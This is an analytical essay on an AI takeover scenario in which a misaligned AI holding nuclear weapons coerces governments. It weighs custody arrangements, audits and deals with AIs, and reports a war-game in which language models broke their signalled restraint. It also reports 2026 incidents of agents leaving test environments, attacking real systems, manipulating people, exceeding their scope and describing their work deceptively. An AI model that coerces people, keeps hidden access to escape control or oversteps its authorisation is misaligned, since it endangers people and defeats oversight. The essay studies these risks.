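The AI could give the weapons to a third party instead of destroying them, and the third party would return them only if the government refused or broke the agreement. Or the AI could keep the weapons but make it impossible to launch them without another party's consent. Both arrangements are meant to preserve the threat while preventing a strike on a government that complies.

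Let r be the chance that the other party would allow a strike after refusal, and s be the chance that it would allow one after compliance. If the AI cannot get around the arrangement, complying reduces the government's expected loss by (rp − sq)L. With p at 0.4 and q at 0.3, the government should refuse if the AI controls the weapons alone. But if r is 0.9 and s is 0.1, complying reduces the expected loss by (0.36 − 0.03) × 100 = 33, and the government should comply.

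It is hard to imagine who would act as this custodian. Even if s were zero, the government would comply only if r were above 0.5, so a state or international body would have to be more likely than not to help a misaligned AI carry out a nuclear strike. By helping, it would become a party to the coercion. A more responsible custodian would keep the weapons whatever happened, which would amount to full surrender. A custodian that could be pressured might also change its mind later, as Qatar did when it froze Iran's money again.

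An automatic vault that opened after a refusal would not need to approve of the strike. But it would have to detect the refusal, so, like an automated launch system, it would have trouble with any demand where a sensor cannot check compliance.

| Arrangement | What happens to the threat | What the government still cannot verify |
|---|---|---|
| Full surrender and dismantling | It disappears | That the AI kept no hidden weapon and cannot get another |
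| Partial surrender | It weakens, perhaps only slightly | That the AI will not use the weapons it kept |
| Custody by a third party | It survives only if the custodian might return the weapons | How the custodian will behave, and whether the AI can take the weapons back |
| Shared launch authority | It survives only if the other party might consent | That every launch really needs that consent |

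### Regaining access by cyber means

An AI that had gained control by cyber means might keep hidden access to the control systems even after people had taken physical possession of the weapons. Inspectors would not find that access by counting warheads. If launch authority were shared, the AI might be able to fake the other party's consent. A custodian would therefore provide much more protection by dismantling the weapons than by keeping them ready to use, because rebuilding them would require physical work that people could watch for.

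A hidden way to regain control of the weapons would not strengthen the AI's threat while the government did not know about it. It would leave the government in more danger than it realised, and the AI could reveal it later to support a new demand. If the government suspected a 10 per cent chance that the AI could regain control, and put the probability that it would then strike at 0.4, q would be 0.04 instead of zero. That is low enough to justify complying if p is still 0.4, but the 10 per cent figure would be little more than a guess.

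Dismantling the surrendered weapons would prevent the AI from regaining them, but not from acquiring others. Fichtlscherer and colleagues report that nine countries had roughly 12,100 nuclear warheads at the beginning of 2025. An AI that had taken over one arsenal might be able to take over another, so the threatened government's safety would also depend on how well every other nuclear power protected its weapons.

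## Why a government might distrust an AI that passed its checks

An AI that wants to keep its leverage will ask a government to rely on a limit on the weapons it still holds. Suppose auditors find no hidden exception to that limit, the launch equipment accepts orders only from the audited model, and the limit binds every known copy. The government's leaders would still risk losing cities if the limit failed. They would probably want to know how other AI systems had behaved under pressure, and they would have political reasons to hesitate that no inspection could remove.

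### Language models in a simulated nuclear crisis

The closest thing to a record of how AI behaves in a nuclear crisis comes from a simulation. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers. Each pair of models played six games, and each model also played a copy of itself, for 21 games and 329 turns in total.

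On every turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, and then chose a public signal of its intentions and an action, which did not have to match the signal. The options ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. The models received only verbal descriptions of these options, but Payne scored them on a scale where 450 is the first use of battlefield nuclear weapons and 1,000 is all-out war.

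Signals matched actions about 70 per cent of the time overall, with rates of 72 to 75 per cent for Claude and GPT-5.2 and 50 per cent for Gemini. The next table sorts Claude's turns by how violent its action was.

| Claude's action | Matched its signal | Milder than its signal | More violent than its signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low (below 200) | 84% | 13% | 3% |
| Middle (200 to 500) | 27% | 3% | 70% |
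| High (above 500) | 40% | 0% | 60% |

Payne thinks Claude was building trust while little was at stake, then exceeding its announcements once nuclear weapons came into play. Some of this pattern may come from how the turns were sorted, because a turn on which Claude announced something mild and did something violent counts as a high-stakes turn. A government would want to know what share of its mild announcements Claude broke. If a model breaks six of its 100 mild announcements with violent moves, and makes four other violent moves that it did announce, then 60 per cent of its violent moves exceeded its announcements, but only 6 per cent of its mild announcements were false.

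GPT-5.2's behaviour is more worrying for anyone relying on an audit. In games without a deadline, it used nuclear weapons only about a sixth of the time and lost every game against another model. In games with a deadline, it used them every time and won 75 per cent. In one game with a deadline, it mostly held back for 18 turns, and Gemini came to discount its threats. On the last turn, facing defeat, GPT-5.2 chose a campaign of nuclear strikes on military targets, and one of the simulation's random accidents turned the campaign into all-out war.

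Payne suggests that training gave GPT-5.2 a high threshold for violence rather than an absolute limit, though he acknowledges that nobody outside OpenAI can prove this. An auditor who had tested the model only without deadlines would probably have passed it. In Cebul and colleagues' survey, a reputation for restraint made assurances more believable, but in Payne's study it left the opponent unprepared.

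Payne also reports that high mutual credibility sped up conflict instead of deterring it. This finding rests mainly on one game, in which two copies of Claude, each rated highly credible, reached nuclear use on turn 4 and finished on turn 7. Two copies of GPT-5.2 were just as credible to each other, but they played all 40 turns without going beyond nuclear signalling. The two Geminis, which had little credibility, crossed the nuclear threshold on turn 1. Three games with such different results are not enough to establish what credibility does. Its effect more plausibly depends on what the other side is credibly committed to doing, and two players who believe each other's threats have no reason to relax if neither has promised anything.

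The simulation has other limits. The rules rewarded escalation, because the side that chose the more violent action generally gained territory, and enough territory won the game. Payne also assigned the leaders' personalities, and described one leader as unpredictable and tolerant of risk. By his account, players saw each other's signals only on the following turn, so a signal could not reassure anyone in time. He accepts that 21 games are too few for firm statistics and that newer models may behave differently.

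Most importantly, no model could bind itself. The simulation therefore shows only how unbound models treat their own announcements. This is a reason to want self-binding, but it isn't evidence about whether self-binding would work.

### AI agents that exceeded their authority in 2026

A government would also have real incidents to consider. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its agents could carry out cyberattacks. Hundreds of the agents left the test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, for about two and a half days. According to Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*, OpenAI concluded that the models' actions were an unintended by-product of their attempts to solve the test. OpenAI called the attack a "warning shot" and evidence that agents can take "dangerous actions that no human directed", as quoted in Los Angeles Times'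 *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026).

OpenAI detected suspicious activity on 19 July, six days after the attack ended, and disclosed its involvement two days later, according to IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears*. OpenAI owned the machines and had strong reason to watch them. A government monitoring a nuclear-armed AI from outside could hardly expect to detect a problem sooner, and a warning six days after a launch would be useless.

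Between July and September, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its models reached real systems during tests that Anthropic had mistakenly connected to the internet. One model read a user's personal information. Another reached a business with a name similar to its fictional target's, downloaded user data and deleted records. A third broke into unrelated accounts before backing off, and a fourth uploaded malicious software that real systems installed.

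The case of the similarly named business suggests that an AI might mistake a real crisis for a test and order a strike that it believes to be harmless. Audits can make this more likely if they put the AI through many realistic tests. Auditors usually worry instead that an AI will recognise a test and behave well only while it lasts. A sincere promise of restraint would not prevent such a strike unless the constraint also applied in simulations.

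In August the UK AI Security Institute reported that Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had used social engineering (manipulating people) to achieve their goals. Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions the institute recorded, and GPT-5.6 Sol took two. Cross (2026), in *AI Agents Security Breach Hit 10 Orgs in 2026*, reports unauthorised action in 10 of 122 test runs, about 8 per cent. If runs were independent, an agent with that rate would have about an even chance of at least one violation in eight runs.

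The institute also tested GPT-6 Astra in a simulated environment with no access to real systems. Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’* reports that Astra completed an attack on targets outside its assigned scope in 29.2 per cent of runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra often recognised the limits of the task in its reasoning and went beyond them anyway. It did this much less often when the researchers told it that anything not specifically listed was out of scope.

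That result suggests that a promise of restraint should be safer if it forbids every launch except those on a short list than if it lists forbidden launches and leaves the rest to the AI. But Astra recognized limits that it then ignored, which shows that an AI can understand a rule without following it.

OpenAI cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, the successor to GPT-6 Astra (Gangwar, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra*, 2026). Saachi Jain, who leads OpenAI's safety systems, said the model did not meet the company's standard for staying within its authorisation (Origo, *Túl veszélyesnek bizonyult az új ChatGPT-modell, az OpenAI inkább nem adja ki*, 2026). It was also more prone to describe its own actions deceptively. Origo notes that GPT-6 Astra had respected more restrictions overall than GPT-5.6 Sol, so obedience to limits improved with one model and partly worsened with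 the next. A government that trusted one version of an AI would therefore have little reason to extend that trust to its successor.

On 18 November OpenAI disclosed that an agent had written scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient, though it never ran them. It wrote them after a reset of its context, the working memory that holds a model's instructions and recent history. OpenAI suspected that the cause was training meant to help models resist malicious instructions, but was not certain. If so, training for one kind of safety had produced a different fault. An outside government examining a constraint would know even less than the developer about what else the training had changed.

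These systems broke limits that people had set for them, usually while pursuing an assigned task, and none had promised a government anything. Their failures are therefore better evidence about reliability than about honesty. The main exception is GPT-6.1 Astra's misleading reports of its own work. A misaligned AI that had chosen its own constraint for strategic reasons might keep it more carefully than an agent keeps a rule that obstructs its task. But a government needs both honesty and reliability, because an unintended strike would be as destructive as a deliberate one.

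The record also has gaps. On 16 November California sued OpenAI over these incidents, and said the company had admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) notes that this is more than OpenAI had disclosed publicly. OpenAI replied that the lawsuit singled it out for a problem that every major AI company has identified. Nobody can calculate how often OpenAI lost control of its agents without knowing how many tests it ran.

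California blames OpenAI more than the agents. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the models "do not behave predictably", but also that the attack on Hugging Face was foreseeable because OpenAI had tested dangerous models in a flawed environment. No court has ruled on these allegations. If California is right, better containment could have prevented the attack, but that would do little to reassure a government facing an AI already outside anyone's control.

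### Whether people believe a machine's commitment

Schwartz and Horowitz surveyed people only about automated threats, and no study seems to have tested an automated promise of restraint. The credibility ratings in Payne's simulation came from models rating each other, so they may be a poor guide to what a cabinet would believe.

Some indirect evidence comes from banks, which already depend on AI agents. According to Reuters' *US banks tighten AI-agent controls after models bypass safety safeguards* (2026), no bank had suffered an incident like the Hugging Face attack, but after it several large and mid-sized US banks restricted which systems their agents could reach, how long they could work and which credentials they held. The banks also kept passwords and activity records out of the agents' reach and planned how to keep operating if they had to shut an agent down.

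The report relies on unnamed sources, but the banks' reaction makes sense. They kept using agents but limited the harm the agents could do if trusted wrongly. A government facing a nuclear-armed AI would probably want to do the same, but it might be unable to because the harm would come from weapons the AI insists on keeping. The banks also reacted to failures at other companies, so an AI could lose a government's trust because of something an unrelated AI had done.

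A government could even lose trust in an AI because of something no AI had done. In November 2026, technical failures disrupted Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase, United Airlines and the US aviation regulator. Markwayne Mullin, the Secretary of Homeland Security, told Fox News that a contact in the technology industry thought superintelligence might be responsible, though he himself was 98 per cent certain that the failures were not cyberattacks. Investigations pointed to ordinary causes, including a router installation and a software bug, and IBTimes UK reported no evidence of malicious activity.

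During a nuclear standoff, similar failures could be much more dangerous. If a warning radar failed a week after a government had complied, some officials would suspect that the AI was preparing to strike. The AI would have to prove that it had not caused the failure, and an audit of its launch constraint would not show that. If the government wrongly decided that the AI had broken its promise, it might attack the AI and end the bargain.

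### The debate on making deals with AIs

Some AI safety researchers already argue that people should bargain with misaligned AIs, though they have weaker AIs in mind. Transformer's *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?* describes how a developer would offer money or computing power to an AI that might try to seize power but could not be sure of succeeding. In return, the AI might provide evidence of its own misalignment or stop hiding its abilities.

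Peter Salib, a law professor who co-wrote *How to Count AIs*, argues that an AI with no way to cooperate has only uncooperative options. He would give AI systems the right to own property and make contracts, as corporations have, whether or not the systems are conscious. Alexa Pan of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, thinks such rights would help but are not essential. She also thinks an AI does not need real desires, as long as its behaviour responds to what people offer.

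A little experimental evidence suggests that some AIs might accept cheap offers. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research and Kyle Fish, who works on the welfare of AI models at Anthropic, gave Claude 3 Opus a chance to object to tasks it disliked instead of deceiving the experimenters, along with a donation of up to $4,000 to causes it chose. Claude took the offer more than 75 per cent of the time, and the researchers paid. But the money changed its behaviour no more than the chance to take its objection to Fish did, and Claude had nothing dangerous to give up.

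The proposals work best when the AI can deliver something that people can check at once, such as a description of flaws it had hidden in some code. A promise of nuclear restraint is more like a promise not to kill anyone, which Transformer calls seemingly impossible to verify. There is also, again, the question of which copies of the AI the promise binds.

An AI would also have reasons to distrust humans. Researchers often deceive models, for example by presenting invented scenarios as real, and Pan expects AIs to be wary because developers have an incentive to trick them into revealing their misalignment. An AI that doubts a government will keep a bargain has a reason to keep a hidden copy or a spare warhead, which raises q, the chance of a strike after compliance.

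One proposal is for AI companies to adopt honesty policies, under which they would attach a credible mark to real offers and compensate AIs they had deceived during safety tests. But many tests depend on deception, so companies that gave it up altogether would lose those tests. A government that wanted both to audit a nuclear-armed AI and to bargain with it would face the same conflict. The most informative test of restraint might be a convincing fake crisis, but an AI that had been through several of those would have little reason to believe a real concession.

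### Who could speak for the human side

Researchers in this debate mostly imagine a developer making the offer. A company could hand over its own computing hardware, but it could not promise that governments would never switch the AI off. Officials would probably also treat a private bargain with a nuclear-armed AI as a threat to national security and try to stop it.

A national leader would have more authority to guarantee that the AI won't be shut down, though perhaps not enough. What happened to the promises made to Libya and Iran suggests that an AI should not expect a leader's successors to feel bound. The AI's hardware might also be spread over several countries, and all of them would then have to agree to the guarantee.

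Even within the United States, federal and state authorities have responded differently to the recent incidents. The White House organised a non-binding agreement on responsible development, which major AI companies have signed, while California is asking a court to order OpenAI to stop and pay damages. If an AI reached terms with a president, a state attorney general might still try to seize the hardware the AI had just received.

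### Whether rival governments would accept the same audit

If one government audits the AI, finds its constraint genuine and complies, other governments would still have to decide whether to believe the result. A rival might suspect that the first government had missed something, or that it had found a way to direct the AI's weapons at others. Letting the rival conduct its own audit might help, but it could mean handing over the weights of a very capable AI, which the first government might be as reluctant to share as a warhead design.

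Governments have not agreed on common tests even for ordinary AI systems. In September 2026 the leaders of Finland and Norway called for international standards, mandatory tests before release and a legal ban on systems that fail. Their proposal did not concern nuclear weapons, but the lack of common tests suggests that governments would enter a crisis without a shared standard of proof.

A sceptical government could make the bargain unsafe for a trusting one. If the AI promised restraint only as long as nobody attacked it, an attack by one government would release it from its promise to all of them. Take the earlier losses of 100 for a strike and 20 for a concession, and suppose that the complying government's own audit has brought q down to 0.05. Suppose also that an attack by someone else would raise the chance of a strike on the complying government to 0.4, the same as after a refusal.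 If a is the chance of such an attack, then

q = 0.4a + 0.05(1 − a)

If a is 0.3, q is 0.155 and the government should still comply, but if a is 0.5, q is 0.225 and it should refuse. q reaches the limit of 0.2 when a is about 0.43. The first government's confidence in its own audit therefore may not be enough, because it also has to estimate how much everyone else distrusts the AI.

The AI could avoid this by making a separate promise to each government, so that an attack by one would not release it from its promise to the others. Each government would then have to verify that the AI could tell who had attacked it. Identifying the attacker could be difficult in a cyberattack, and a government that opposed the bargain might try to make its attack look like someone else's.

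### Short deadlines and AI inspectors

An AI that makes a nuclear demand can also set the deadline, which may be short. President Bush gave Saddam Hussein 48 hours to leave Iraq. The auditors in Taylor and colleagues' game spent 240 person-hours on five models, equivalent to ten people working for 24 hours straight, and still misjudged most of them. An audit completed in 48 hours would be shallow unless most of the preparation had happened before the crisis, and a government cannot prepare to audit an AI it has not discovered.

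An AI with a genuine constraint has reason to allow time for checks, because its promise is more credible once the government has verified the constraint. A very short deadline is therefore some evidence of bad faith, but not strong evidence, because an honest AI might also set one for fear that the government would use the extra time to find and destroy its weapons.

Governments short of time would probably use other AIs as inspectors, but a recent incident gives them some reason for caution. The agents that attacked Hugging Face communicated with one another through channels that OpenAI had not approved. Those agents were working on similar tasks, and nothing suggests that an inspector would collude with the AI it was inspecting. But a government would have to consider the possibility, especially if both were built from the same model.

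An honest AI inspector might also misjudge what it saw. In another of Payne's deadline games, Gemini warned that GPT-5.2's empty threats might hide a real move towards a strategic strike. But it then predicted only a nuclear threat, and GPT-5.2 escalated so far that an accident led to all-out war. Models could also err in the opposite direction. Payne cites Lamparth and colleagues (2024), who found language models significantly more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. A government could use older, weaker models that it understood better, but they would be more likely to miss what a stronger AI had hidden.

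### Whether to reward a nuclear threat

Even a government that fully believed the AI might refuse its demand, because complying could encourage this AI or another one to make more demands of the same kind. With p at 0.4 and q at 0.05, complying with the first demand reduces the expected loss from a strike by 35 but requires a concession worth 20, so the government gains 15. If it expects to comply with later demands too, it expects to lose 25 on each, 20 from the concession and 5 from the remaining risk of a strike. Complying with the first demand is then a mistake if it leads to more than 0.6 additional demands on average, since 0.6 × 25 = 15.

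Good verification could make this problem worse. When nobody can prove restraint, coercion tends to fail, and other AIs have little reason to try it. They would learn from a successful audit that governments give in, and what kind of proof persuades them to. Transformer raises a milder version of this worry about deals with weaker AIs. If a company pays $5,000 for each piece of evidence that an AI has schemed against it, the AI may learn to scheme and keep the evidence to sell.

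Based on Salib's argument, governments might get around this by letting AIs earn money and make contracts, while refusing anything demanded under threat. An AI that could get most of what it wanted by trade would have less reason to threaten anyone. This might discourage some AIs from seeking weapons, but it would not help much against one that already had them and wanted something no government would sell, such as permanent protection from being switched off.

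A policy of refusal also works only if the AI believes it before making its threat. Once the AI has the weapons, the government's expected loss is 40 if it refuses and 25 if it complies, and its leaders may care more about their own cities than about the precedent. They could try to concede in secret, as the United States did in 1962 when it agreed to remove its missiles from Turkey. Secrecy would limit the precedent, but rival governments would then have no audit to examine and good reason to suspect the terms.
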